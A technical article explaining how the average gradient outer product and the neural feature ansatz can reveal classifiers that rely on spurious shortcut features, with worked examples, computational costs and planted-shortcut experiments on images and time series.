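# Detecting reliance on spurious features with the average gradient outer product

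## Spurious features, input gradients and the neural feature ansatz

The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is a matrix that summarises how strongly a trained model's output responds to small changes in each direction of its input. Statisticians have studied it since the early 1990s, and engineers use it to find which simulation inputs matter. It entered the study of neural networks in 2022, when four researchers conjectured that a network's weights come to mirror this matrix during training. If the conjecture holds, the AGOP offers a way to look, with little computation, for classifiers that get the right answers by relying on patterns that will stop holding, a common fault in machine learning.

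The usual example of a spurious feature is grass in photographs of cows. Most such photographs contain grass, so a classifier that has learned to detect grass will label most cows correctly, even in test photographs from the same collection. But it will miss a cow on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe this failure in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, along with its converse, in which a network may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

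Grass is a spurious feature here, meaning a property of the input that correlates with the label in the training data for reasons that may not hold when the model is used. A spurious feature that a trained model relies on is a shortcut. A model relies on a feature to the extent that its predictions change when someone changes that feature and keeps the rest of the input the same.

Testing on held-out data may not reveal that a model relies on a spurious feature, as a toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows. They trained a small fully connected network (one in which every unit receives every output of the layer before) to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at top right or bottom left, and the moons at top left or bottom right. The network could solve this task by at least three rules, using shape, position, or the number of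 white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules give the same answers on new pictures with the same layout. When the experimenters moved the shapes around, accuracy fell to chance, which showed that the network had learned position. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken this shortcut, so the outcome depends on the model's design as well as on the data.

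### Present, represented, relied on

Discussions of shortcuts often conflate three questions: whether the spurious feature is present in the data, whether the model represents it so that it can be read from the internal activations, and whether the predictions depend on it. Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the other two.

A classifier may not rely on every spurious feature in its training data. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes datasets with five planted shortcuts, which are spurious features that experimenters add so that they know what a model could rely on. The classifiers learned only four of them, so someone who inspected only the data would have wrongly concluded that they relied on the fifth.

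A network can represent a feature without relying on it. Suppose a network's early layers compute how green the background is, but every later weight that carries this value towards the output is set to zero. The early layers still encode the greenness, but no prediction depends on it. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares real networks trained on skewed data with networks trained on clean data and separates the damage into two processes. Shallow layers contribute mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and deep layers mostly by losing features the task needs. Searching the model for the spurious feature would detect only the first process.

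The AGOP bears on the question of dependence.

### From one gradient to the AGOP

A model takes an input x with d coordinates, such as the pixel values of an image, and outputs a number f(x). For a classifier, f(x) might be a logit, the raw score for a class before the model turns it into a probability. The gradient ∇f(x) is the column vector of the d partial derivatives of f at x. Each partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes as one coordinate changes and the others stay fixed. Along any unit vector v, the output changes at the rate ∇f(x)ᵀv.

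A gradient belongs to a single input. The AGOP combines the gradients at n inputs x₁, …, xₙ:

A = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Each term is a column times a row, which gives a d × d matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the product of the j-th and k-th partial derivatives. The diagonal of the AGOP averages squared derivatives, so positive and negative values don't cancel as they can in a plain average of the gradients. If brightening a pixel raises the score on half the images and lowers it by the same amount on the other half, the average derivative is zero, even though the model responds to that pixel on every image.

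Most of the matrix's usefulness comes from one identity. For any direction v of length 1,

vᵀAv = (1/n) Σᵢ (∇f(xᵢ)ᵀv)²

Multiplying the average gradient outer product G = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ by a vector v on both sides gives vᵀGv = (1/n) Σᵢ (∇f(xᵢ)ᵀv)², the mean squared directional derivative of the model f along v. An auditor who suspects that a model responds to a certain pattern of pixels can therefore write the pattern as v and compute this one number. If it is zero, the derivative of the output along v is zero at every input in the average.

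When v points along a single coordinate, the identity gives a diagonal entry of A, so the AGOP diagonal holds the mean squared derivative for each coordinate. For image models, people draw this diagonal as an image that is bright at the pixels to which the output is sensitive. Over all directions, the mean squared derivative is largest along the top eigenvector of A, where it equals the corresponding eigenvalue. The top eigenvectors are the directions along which small changes move the output most, on average over the inputs used.

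*Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (Constantine, Dow and Wang, 2013) illustrates the value of the eigenvectors with the function f(x₁, x₂) = exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂). Its gradient is f times the vector (0.7, 0.3), so the AGOP is c times the matrix with rows (0.49, 0.21) and (0.21, 0.09), where c > 0 is the average of f². The diagonal entries, 0.49c and 0.09c, suggest that both inputs matter, the first about five times as much as the second. One eigenvector points along (0.7, 0.3) with eigenvalue 0.58c. The other points along (−0.3, 0.7) with eigenvalue zero, so lowering x₁ by 0.3 and raising x₂ by 0.7 leaves the output unchanged. The function therefore has only one effective input, 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂, which the diagonal alone doesn't show.

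Trivedi, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *A Consistent Estimator of the Expected Gradient Outerproduct*, generated data from a function of 50 inputs with steeply declining importance and used estimated gradients to weight differences between data points in a regression. Weighting each coordinate by its average absolute derivative worked well until they randomly rotated the inputs, after which it worked much less well. Using the full expected gradient outer product matrix worked about equally well with or without the rotation.

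Two limits follow from the definition. First, derivatives describe the effect of very small changes, while reliance concerns changes of any size. Replacing grass with sand, for example, changes thousands of pixels by a lot. Second, a direction v is a fixed pattern in fixed places, so it can represent a mark that always sits in the same corner of the image but represents grass poorly, because grass varies in position and texture between photographs.

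For a model with m outputs, the AGOP is the average of J(xᵢ)ᵀJ(xᵢ), where the rows of the Jacobian J(x) are the gradients of the outputs. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) point out in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* that JᵀJ is the sum of the outer products of the separate gradients. The AGOP of a ten-class classifier therefore combines the sensitivities of all ten logits and does not show which class a pixel affects.

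Statisticians studied the average gradient outer product before it had that name. Härdle and Stoker (1987), in *Investigating Smooth Multiple Regression by the Method of Average Derivatives*, a working paper whose journal version followed in 1989, used average derivatives to find the relative influence of each predictor without specifying the shape of the nonlinear function. Samarov studied the outer-product matrix itself in 1993. Statisticians call its population version the expected gradient outer product, and Trivedi and Wang (2020), in *The Expected Jacobian Outerproduct*, extended it to several classes. Engineers use the same matrix in work on active subspaces, a term that Constantine and colleagues take from Russi's 2010 doctoral thesis. Constantine and Gleich (2014), in *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo*, note that statisticians must first estimate an unknown function from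 noisy data, whereas engineers already have the function as a simulation. With a trained network, the function is also already available and software can compute its gradient at any input, so the only remaining issues are which inputs to use and how much computation the averaging takes.

### The neural feature ansatz

*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) related the AGOP to the network's weights. The first layer of a fully connected network begins by multiplying the input by a weight matrix W, which stretches a unit vector v to length ‖Wv‖. Since ‖Wv‖² = vᵀWᵀWv, the matrix WᵀW, called the neural feature matrix (NFM), measures how much the layer amplifies a given direction, much as the AGOP measures how much the final output responds to it.

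The neural feature ansatz (NFA), in its 2022 version, is the conjecture that after training each layer's NFM is proportional to the AGOP taken at that layer's input. (An ansatz is an assumed form that is checked afterwards.) Tansley and colleagues state it for the first layer as WᵀW ∝ A^α for some α > 0, and attribute α = 1/2 to the version published in *Science* in 2024. The exponent doesn't change the eigenvectors or their order, only how large the leading eigenvalues are relative to the rest.

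A simple case motivates the neural feature ansatz. If the first layer starts at zero and learns by gradient descent from a single example x, every update to W is a column vector times xᵀ. W therefore always has the form uxᵀ, and WᵀW is a multiple of xxᵀ. By the chain rule, the gradient of the output with respect to the input is Wᵀ times another vector, so it is a multiple of x. Its outer product is also a multiple of xxᵀ, so the two matrices are proportional. With many examples, the updates no longer all share the same xᵀ, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove the general statement only under further restrictions on how the network starts and which layers train.

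The rest of the support is experimental. The same researchers trained five-hidden-layer networks on 121 tabular classification tasks and found a median correlation above 0.85 between NFM and AGOP. On four tasks using photographs of celebrities' faces, such as detecting a smile or a necktie, the first-layer correlations ranged from 0.970 to 0.998. The *Science* version, *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks*, added evidence from convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers, the architecture behind current language models. However, Tansley and colleagues constructed a nonlinear network for which no exponent makes the two matrices match.

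The ansatz is useful to an auditor because the NFM takes only one matrix multiplication to compute, while the AGOP requires a set of suitable inputs and a gradient at each of them. If the ansatz holds for the model in question, the first layer's weights alone show what the model responds to, so an auditor who receives a network without its training data can still look for shortcuts. Radhakrishnan and colleagues stress the reverse inference, that the AGOP recovers the first layer's NFM without access to the network's internals.

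Using the NFM is riskier than using the AGOP, because the AGOP measures sensitivity by definition, while the NFM does so only if the ansatz holds for that network. It clearly fails for one network in a 2022 demonstration. The researchers trained two networks to detect glasses in photographs of faces, with the first layer of one frozen at its random starting values. Both fitted the training data equally well. The diagonal of the NFM developed a glasses-shaped pattern in the fully trained network but did not change in the frozen one, so an auditor reading those weights would have learned nothing. Ordinary training also leaves traces of the starting values in the weights. For the tabular tasks, the researchers started the first layer near zero and subtracted each layer's initial weights before computing its NFM, but an outsider with only the finished model may not be able to do this.

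The 2022 paper also uses the ansatz to explain why models come to rely on shortcuts. Spurious features are often simpler than the features people would call causes, and they correlate strongly with the label. Changing them therefore affects a trained model's prediction more than changing other features does, and under the ansatz the weights amplify the features that affect the prediction most. This plausibly explains how reliance on a shortcut strengthens, but it explains less well how that reliance begins, since it starts from a model whose predictions already depend on the simple feature.

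Neither matrix shows whether a feature is spurious. Large diagonal entries for pixels around the eyes are expected in a glasses detector but would suggest a problem in a necktie detector. Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite classifiers that used surgeons' ink marks on the skin to predict malignant lesions. A gradient can show that the ink affects the prediction, but recognising that the ink reflects a doctor's suspicion rather than the disease itself requires knowing how the photographs came about. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about their stars and moons, which people expect a classifier to tell apart by shape even though nothing in the training pictures favours shape over position.

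## Computing the statistic on a trained model: steps, choices and cost

To audit a trained classifier with the AGOP, an auditor needs the model, some inputs, and software that can differentiate the model's output with respect to its input. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose the inputs.
2. Choose the output to differentiate: a logit or a probability, for one class or for all of them.
3. Run each input through the model and take one backward pass per chosen output. A backward pass applies the chain rule from the output back to the input and yields the whole gradient at once.
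4. Square the entries of each gradient, add them to a running total, and divide by the number of inputs at the end. The result is the AGOP diagonal.
5. Extract the top few eigenvectors of the AGOP.
6. Look through the diagonal and the eigenvectors for anything that should not matter to the task.
7. Test each suspicion by an intervention: change the suspect feature in real inputs, keep the rest, and see how the predictions move.

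Constantine and Gleich give nearly the same steps 1 to 5 for engineering simulations. *AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) gives the diagonal version for image classifiers.

A model with two inputs is enough to show most of what can go wrong. Let x_core measure the property that defines the class, and let x_tag be 1 if a certain tag appears in the corner of the image and 0 if it doesn't. The tag is spurious. The model's logit is f = x_core + 4x_tag, so its gradient is (1, 4) at every input and the AGOP is

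A = [[1, 4], [4, 16]]

The diagonal entries sum to 17 (the trace), and the tag's entry is 16 of that, or 94%. Pasternak (2025), in *K-Inverse-RFM*, interprets an off-diagonal entry as the similarity between the ways two features change the output. Here it is positive because both features raise the logit. The top eigenvector is (1, 4)/√17, or about (0.24, 0.97), with eigenvalue 17. It mixes the two features because a small step of fixed length raises the logit most if it changes both. An auditor therefore can't count on a shortcut having its own eigenvector.

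### How many inputs, and which ones

In the example, one input is enough to compute the exact AGOP because the gradient is the same at every input. A real network's gradient differs from image to image, so the average has sampling error.

This error is easy to estimate for the diagonal entries. Constantine and Diaz (2015) explain in *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* that engineers already use these entries under the name derivative-based global sensitivity measures. The standard error of an entry is the standard deviation of the squared derivatives divided by √n. Suppose a network's derivative with respect to the tag is 4 on a tenth of the images and 0 on the rest, so the true diagonal entry is 1.6. With 100 images the standard error is 0.48, or 30% of the entry, and with 2,500 images it is about 0.1, or 6%.

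Constantine and Gleich recommend using αk log(m) gradients to estimate the eigenvectors, where m is the number of coordinates, k is the number of eigenvalues of interest and α is a multiplier between 2 and 10. A colour image of 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 coordinates, so the recommendation for five eigenvalues is between 100 and 510 images. For 224 by 224 pixels it is between 120 and 600, so image size has little effect on the number of images needed.

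This rule is probably too optimistic for some networks. The theorem behind it also contains the factor L²/λ₁, where L is the largest norm the gradient can have and λ₁ is the top eigenvalue. L² is at least as large as the trace, so if the model responds about equally to all m directions, the factor is at least about m. This is consistent with a result in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026), where the average over independent inputs settles once the inputs far outnumber the dimensions. A few hundred images may be enough for a model that responds mainly to a handful of directions, but a model that responds to many could need tens of thousands. *Learning the subspace of variation for global optimization of functions* (2024) gives a related bound for a weaker guarantee, that an estimated eigenvalue is at least a chosen fraction of the true one. Its proof also needs control over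 very large gradients. A few images with huge gradients can dominate an average of squares, so it is worth plotting the gradient norms before trusting the average.

Estimating the top eigenvectors reliably also requires a gap in the eigenvalues. In Constantine and Gleich's bound, the error in the subspace spanned by the first k eigenvectors is inversely proportional to the gap between eigenvalue k and the next one. Suppose the three largest eigenvalues are 10, 9 and 2. The gap is 1 for the first eigenvector alone but 7 for the first two together, so the estimate of the plane they span is more reliable than the estimate of the first eigenvector. In an example from Constantine and Diaz, the function f(x) = ‖x‖² on a cube, all the eigenvalues are equal, so there is no single top direction.

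Constantine and Gleich use the bootstrap to check how stable the result is. They draw n gradients with replacement from the n already computed, recompute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors, and repeat this between 100 and 10,000 times. This needs no further backward passes, but they warn that the bootstrap reflects only the inputs in the sample. Suppose the tag appears on 1% of images and the network responds to it only where it appears. A random sample of 200 images then has a 13% chance of containing no tag, in which case every bootstrap replicate would show no reliance on it. An auditor who suspects a particular feature should make sure the sample includes enough images that have it.

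Held-out images are a better default than training images. The result in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* covers fresh inputs, and reusing the training inputs would require a separate argument, because the fitted model depends on them. Katakam offers an option to average only over images that the model classifies correctly, so that mistakes early in training don't contaminate the statistics. This seems unwise in an audit for shortcuts, because the model often misclassifies the images on which a shortcut points to the wrong class, and the option would exclude those mistakes.

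### Logit or probability

With two classes, the model turns the logit f into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), and the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of f. An image with x_core = 0 and no tag has f = 0, and an image with x_core = 4 and the tag has f = 8. The multiplier p(1 − p) is 0.25 for the first image and 0.000335 for the second. The AGOP squares this multiplier, so the second image, where the prediction is confident, counts about 556,000 times less than the first, where it is undecided. If the auditor had used the logit instead, the two images would have counted equally.

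Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, derive the same vanishing factor for classifiers with many classes. This factor is a particular problem when looking for shortcuts, because a strong shortcut tends to make the model confident on exactly the images that contain it, and those images then contribute almost nothing to the average.

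The logit has a different defect. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) points out that adding the same quantity to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. However, it can change the gradients of the logits by any amount. If the second class in the example has a logit of 0 and we add 10x_sky to both logits, where x_sky is the brightness of the background, the model makes the same predictions with the same confidence. But in the AGOP of the first logit, the background now has a diagonal entry of 100, against 16 for the tag, so an auditor would wrongly report the background as a shortcut.

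Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities for this reason, but they make an exception for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. The AGOP is one of these methods. They also suggest the logarithm of the probability, but for two classes its gradient is (1 − p) times the gradient of f, so it is still tiny at f = 8. The difference between the two logits avoids both problems, because the common term cancels and the difference doesn't flatten as the probability approaches 1. With more classes, an auditor can subtract the mean of all the logits from each one.

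Logits can also flatten, though for other reasons. Miglani and colleagues faded in ImageNet photographs from a blank image while recording the logit of the correct class. For Inception-v3, the logit had on average completed 90% of its rise by the time the photograph was 28% faded in. Gradients from the remaining stretch were noisier and ranked the pixels less faithfully. When the researchers deleted pixels in order of rank, the gap between deleting the top-ranked pixels first and deleting the bottom-ranked pixels first was 0.16, compared with 0.28 for gradients from the steep stretch. The AGOP uses gradients at the finished photograph, which is the end of the flat stretch, so a dark area on its diagonal is weak evidence that the model does not use the pixels there.

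*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) compares the two choices of output on three datasets and finds that the results of gradient-based methods vary significantly between them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues didn't face this choice in their image experiments because their networks had no softmax (the function that turns logits into probabilities) and were trained with squared error on labels coded as 0 and 1. Most classifiers in use have a softmax, so an auditor should state which output a map describes.

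### One class or all of them

A backward pass computes the gradient of one output, so the AGOP of all the logits takes one pass per logit for each input, or two million passes for 2,000 images and 1,000 classes. Katakam differentiates only the logit of each image's predicted class, which takes one pass per image.

Random signs give an estimate for all outputs with the same amount of computation. For each image, multiply every logit by +1 or −1 at random, add them up, and differentiate the sum. The outer product of this gradient equals JᵀJ on average, because the random signs make the cross terms between different logits average to zero. In the example, if the two logits are f and −f, the full answer is 2A. When the two signs are equal, the sum is zero and so is its gradient. When they differ, the sum is 2f or −2f, whose gradient has the outer product 4A. The two cases are equally likely,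 so the average is 2A. The estimate from a single image is very noisy, but the noise averages out over images along with the rest of the sampling error.

### Average gradient and average outer product

It would be simpler to average the gradients themselves. The two averages are related by

A = ḡḡᵀ + C

where ḡ is the mean gradient and C is the covariance matrix of the gradients across inputs. The mean gradient therefore misses everything in C. In the original example C is zero and nothing is lost. If the tag instead raised the logit by 4 on half of the images and lowered it by 4 on the rest, it would cancel out of the mean gradient, leaving (1, 0), while the AGOP would be [[1, 0], [0, 16]].

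Gradients can cancel in the mean even if the model treats the tag the same way everywhere. If the two logits are f and −f and the auditor differentiates the logit of the predicted class, the gradient is (1, 4) for images that the model assigns to the first class and (−1, −4) for the others. If the model predicts the two classes equally often, the mean gradient is zero for both features, but the outer products don't cancel because they are the same for both signs.

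*Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) computes a shortcut score from average gradients separately for each class, so gradients from different classes don't cancel out. These are gradients of the training loss, so they also shrink when the model is confident and correct.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues remark that the AGOP becomes a covariance matrix if one first centres the gradients by subtracting their mean. Centring would be a bad idea here because every gradient in the original example equals the mean, so the result would be a matrix of zeros even though the model relies heavily on the tag.

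One advantage of the mean gradient is that its sign shows whether the output rises or falls, on average, as a feature increases. Constantine and Diaz make the same point when they compare squared measures with regression coefficients. An auditor who finds a bright patch on the diagonal will want to know which class it favours, and can accumulate the mean gradient and the average gradient outer product in the same pass.

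### Units

Suppose someone stores the tag as a brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1. The model is now written f = x_core + (4/255)x_tag. The derivative for the tag falls to 0.0157 and its square to 0.00025, while the core feature's entry stays at 1. The core feature now ranks ahead of the tag by a factor of about 4,000, reversing the earlier order, although the model hasn't changed. The top eigenvector is now almost entirely the core feature.

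Multiplying each derivative by the standard deviation of its feature removes the effect of the feature's scale. Let x_core have standard deviation 1, and let the tag appear on half of the images. The tag's standard deviation is then 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale and 127.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. Its scaled derivative is 4 × 0.5 = 2 on the first scale and (4/255) × 127.5 = 2 on the second. On both scales, the scaled AGOP is [[1, 2], [2, 4]], and the tag accounts for 4/5 of the trace.

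Engineers usually rescale by range instead. Constantine and Gleich assume that every input covers the same range, and Constantine and Diaz map each input to the interval from −1 to 1. The two conventions give different results for rare features. If the tag appears on only 1% of images, its standard deviation drops to about 0.1 and its share of the trace to 14%, although adding the tag to an image still raises the logit by 4. Scaling by standard deviation measures how much a feature contributes to the variation of the output over this set of images. Scaling by range comes closer to measuring reliance, and is safer if a tag that is rare now might become common in use.

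The problem is worse for tables, where one column may hold ages and the next incomes, than for images, whose pixels mostly share one scale. Images have a related problem. If a pixel is black (zero) in every training image, a fully connected first layer gets no signal from it, and the weights attached to that pixel keep their random starting values unless the training procedure shrinks unused weights. The pixel's diagonal entry can then be well above zero even though the model learned nothing from it. Scaling by standard deviation removes such entries.

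### Memory and time

The full AGOP of a 96 by 96 colour image has 27,648² entries, about 764 million, and takes about 3 GB at four bytes each. Radhakrishnan and colleagues computed correlations between matrices of this size but left the matrices out of a figure because they were too large to show. A 224 by 224 colour image, a common input size for image classifiers, has 150,528 coordinates, so its AGOP has 22.7 billion entries and takes about 91 GB. Storing only half of the symmetric matrix reduces this to 45 GB. *ParaDeAl* (2026), which deals with a matrix of the same form in regression, calls 40 GB at 100,000 coordinates prohibitive.

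Few audits need the full matrix. For 224 by 224 images, the diagonal takes about 600 KB, and Constantine and Diaz note that ranking single inputs requires no eigenvectors.

The eigenvectors can also be computed without forming the full matrix. If the n gradients are the rows of a matrix G, then A = GᵀG/n. The Gram matrix of the gradients, K = GGᵀ/n, is only n × n and has the same non-zero eigenvalues as A. With 2,000 gradients, G takes 221 MB for the smaller images and 1.2 GB for the larger ones, while K takes 16 MB for both. If u is a unit eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ > 0, then Gᵀu/√(nλ) is the matching unit eigenvector of A. With three images in the core-and-tag example, every entry of K is 17/3. The top eigenvector of K is (1, 1, 1)/√3, with eigenvalue 17, and the formula gives (1, 4)/√17, the top eigenvector of A.

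*Learning gradients on manifolds* (2010) already used this trick to compute the eigenvectors of a gradient outer product in time proportional to n²d + n³, and *ViViT* (2021) applies it to a matrix of the same form that describes the curvature of a network's training loss. An estimate from n gradients of one output has at most n non-zero eigenvalues, even if the true matrix has more.

Another route is to multiply by A repeatedly without forming it. Since Av = Gᵀ(Gv)/n, each multiplication takes two passes over G. Power iteration starts from a random vector, multiplies it by A, rescales it to length 1 and repeats, which turns the vector towards the top eigenvector. In the example, one multiplication takes (1, 0) to (1, 4), which already points along the top eigenvector. In general, the number of rounds depends on the eigenvalue gap. For a block of t eigenvectors, *Statistical-Computational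 Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis* (2026) gives this number as the logarithm of the ratio of the dimension to the permitted error, divided by 1 − λₜ₊₁/λₜ. *ParaDeAl* finds that, over many rounds, forming the full matrix reduces the arithmetic only if the number of coordinates is below about 2n. With 2,000 gradients and 27,648 coordinates, the two-pass route takes 111 million multiplications per round, against 764 million with the full matrix.

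Computing the gradients is quick. In Katakam's larger experiment, which used 64 by 64 images and an 18-layer network, each gradient took 11 to 20 milliseconds, so the 3,962 training images would take about a minute. Integrated gradients, a common method for explaining single predictions, used 50 gradients per image. Katakam also describes collecting the diagonal while the network trains. For an audit, it is better to collect it afterwards, because an average collected during training includes gradients from earlier versions of the model.

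These steps require access to the model's internals. An auditor who can only submit inputs and read scores has to estimate each partial derivative by changing one coordinate slightly at a time, which takes 27,649 queries for one 96 by 96 image and nearly 14 million for 500 of them.

### Reading the weights instead

The first layer's NFM takes even less computation and needs no data. Its diagonal contains the squared lengths of the columns of W. For a layer of 1,024 units on 96 by 96 images, computing the diagonal means squaring 28 million numbers once. The top eigenvectors can be computed from the 1,024 by 1,024 matrix WWᵀ, as before.

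The core-and-tag model shows how the NFM can mislead when the ansatz fails. If a single hidden unit computes x_core + 4x_tag and the output copies it, then W = (1, 4) and the NFM equals the AGOP. The same function can be built with two hidden units that copy one feature each and an output layer that multiplies them by 1 and 4. The AGOP is unchanged, but the NFM is now [[1, 0], [0, 1]], which makes the two features look equally important. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) proves something similar for networks that learn a target depending on a single direction. Every exact fit has the same gradient outer product, whether or not the hidden units line up with that direction. The paper treats this as a blind spot because it studies the hidden units, but it is an advantage of the AGOP for someone who wants to know what the predictions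 depend on.

Depth distorts the NFM further. Tansley and colleagues prove that in an L-layer linear network whose weights start out balanced between layers, the first layer's NFM equals the AGOP raised to the power 1/L. If the top eigenvalue of the AGOP is 10,000 times the second, the same ratio in the first layer's NFM is only 6.3 for a five-layer network, so a dominant shortcut would look like a modest preference.

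In a convolutional network, the first-layer weights are even less informative about a tag in the corner. The same filters are applied across the whole image, so the NFM can show which textures or edges the layer amplifies but not where they matter.

### Inspecting the result and intervening

The diagonal is easiest to read when the suspect feature stays in one place. Katakam tested this on 8 by 8 images in which a four-pixel shape determines the class, and measured the overlap between the bright part of the diagonal and the shape's pixels, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap was 0.24 when the shape stayed in a fixed position, against 0.06 for a random map. When the shape moved and turned from image to image, the overlap fell to 0.08, barely better than random, although the network still classified the images well. A diagonal with no clear pattern may therefore mean that the model relies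 on a feature that moves.

If something does stand out, the next step is to intervene on it. In the example, the auditor deletes the tag from every image that has it and leaves x_core alone. This lowers the logit by 4 for each image, but the effect on the prediction varies. An image at f = 8 drops to f = 4, so its probability falls from 0.9997 to 0.98 and the label stays the same. A tagged image with x_core = −1 drops from f = 3 to f = −1, so its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.27 and the label flips. On a test set full of easy images, counting only flipped labels would understate the model's reliance on the tag, so it makes sense to record the change in the logit as well.

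Editing a patch of a real photograph can disturb the model simply because the result looks odd. An equally large edit where the diagonal entries are small gives a baseline for this effect. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used this kind of comparison when they audited a face classifier. They replaced the region where the diagonal entries were large and, separately, the region that should have mattered, then compared the losses in accuracy.

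## Planted shortcuts: a digit, a star and a single time point

A direct way to test the AGOP as a shortcut detector is to plant a shortcut, train a network on the altered data and check whether the diagonal has large values where the shortcut was planted. Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran three such experiments on images in 2022. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* reports a fourth, from 2025, which summarises the gradients differently.

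### A digit and a star

The first experiment used 50,000 images, each joining a small photograph from CIFAR-10 to a handwritten digit from MNIST. The digit always matched the class of the photographed object, so a network could classify the image from either half. After training, the NFM diagonal of a network with five hidden layers was bright on the digit and dark on the photograph. The AGOP also showed that the output was most sensitive to the digit's pixels. The correlation between the two matrices was 0.8504, lower than the 0.97 or more that the same researchers found for photographs of faces.

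Earlier interventions on the same task support this reading, which the diagonal alone doesn't prove. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task, which joins zeros to cars and ones to trucks. Shuffling the digits between images, so that they no longer matched the labels, lowered the networks' score for separating the two classes to 0.5, which is chance. Shuffling the photographs instead left the score at 1, which is perfect. The networks relied entirely on the digit, so a working detector should produce a diagonal that is dark on the photograph.

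*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) found much the same with all ten classes, using test images that paired digits and photographs at random. But the preference may not be inevitable. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a method, based on the spectral dynamics of training, that finds networks that use the photograph.

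In the second experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues added a star to the upper left corner of 1,000 photographs of planes and trucks, gold for trucks and black for planes. The star fits in a box 7 pixels wide and 8 tall, which is 0.6% of a 96 by 96 image. Both diagonals were bright at the star, and the researchers concluded that the network relied on the star alone.

In both experiments, the first layer's weights started very close to zero, so their random initial values contributed little to the NFM. On their tabular tasks, the researchers found that the NFM and the AGOP agreed more closely when the initial weights were smaller.

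### A test set that carries the star

The third experiment used fewer images and unequal classes, with 500 planes and 53 trucks. 80% of these images went into training and the rest into validation. The colour of the star again indicated the class. The test set had 800 images of each class.

A network with two hidden layers soon classified nearly all the training images correctly, but its test accuracy was still about 80%. As training continued, the star's pixels became brighter in the NFM and test accuracy rose to 99.38%, or 10 mistakes in 1,600 images.

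Radhakrishnan and colleagues present this as an example of grokking, a jump in test accuracy long after training accuracy has levelled off. Here the jump came from learning a shortcut, although such a jump usually suggests that a network has learned the general rule. The test images contain the star too, since otherwise learning it could not have raised test accuracy. Before the jump, the network must have used less reliable features, probably including what planes and trucks look like. On photographs without a star, it might well do worse after the jump than before.

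Swapping the colours of the stars in the test images would have shown whether a network relied on the star. A network that relied only on the star would get almost every image wrong, while one that ignored it would score the same as before. Without such a test, a developer who looked only at test accuracy would have chosen the later network, but checking the diagonal of the average gradient outer product would have alerted them to its possible reliance on the star.

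The researchers repeated the experiment with a recursive feature machine (RFM), an algorithm that alternates between fitting a predictor and reweighting its inputs by the predictor's AGOP. Training accuracy was 100% throughout, and test accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100%. They had slowed the algorithm down to make the change visible. Without this, test accuracy reached 100% within one round. The RFM result is better evidence about the mechanism than the network result, because only the reweighting changes between rounds. In the network, the star became brighter as accuracy rose, but many other things were changing too.

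### A spike at one time point

The time series study turns the gradients into a single number per class, so nobody has to judge a picture. For each class c and time point t, it averages the gradient of the training loss L over the n_c training series in the class and takes the absolute value:

δ(t, c) = |(1/n_c) Σᵢ ∂L/∂xᵢₜ|

The score for the class is the largest of these values divided by their sum over all time points. The score is 1/T if the average gradient is spread evenly over T time points, and 1 if it is all at one point. The method reports a shortcut when a class scores above 0.15.

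This score can rank features differently from the AGOP diagonal because opposite signs cancel in a mean gradient. Suppose the derivative at the first time point is −1 for every series in a class, while at the second it is +2 for half of them and −2 for the rest. The class gets the maximum score of 1 entirely from the first time point, even though that point contributes only a fifth of the AGOP diagonal's total. The score favours features that shift the model's output in the same direction for every series in the class, as a fixed mark should. It could miss a shortcut whose effect depends on the rest of the series.

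The researchers planted the shortcut by adding a spike at the first time point of every training series in one class. They left the other class and the test data unchanged, so the damage was visible in test accuracy, unlike in the star experiment. On the GunPoint dataset, test accuracy fell from 90% to 49%, which is about chance for two classes. The score of the class with the spike rose from 0.036 to 0.218.

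The study began with 40 two-class datasets from a public archive and kept the 24 in which the spike clearly harmed test performance. It trained an 18-layer residual network on each dataset with and without the spike.

| Classes scored | Result at the 0.15 threshold |
|---|---|
| Class with the spike | 19 of 24 detected |
| Other class in the same dataset | 20 of 24 correctly left alone |
| Both classes, no spike in the data | 48 of 48 correctly left alone |

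The highest score without a spike was 0.1457, just below the threshold of 0.15. If the researchers chose that threshold after seeing these scores, the absence of false alarms in the last row is weak evidence about how the test would perform on new datasets. Series also differ in length, which matters because an even spread gives a score of 0.042 for the shortest series (24 points) and 0.001 for the longest (900 points).

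The five misses are informative because the shortcut had visibly harmed all 24 networks. In one miss, on the DodgerLoopWeekend dataset, the score of the class with the spike fell from 0.067 to 0.025. On the SharePriceIncrease dataset, both classes exceeded the threshold but the class without the spike scored higher, so the method would have directed an auditor mainly to the wrong class.

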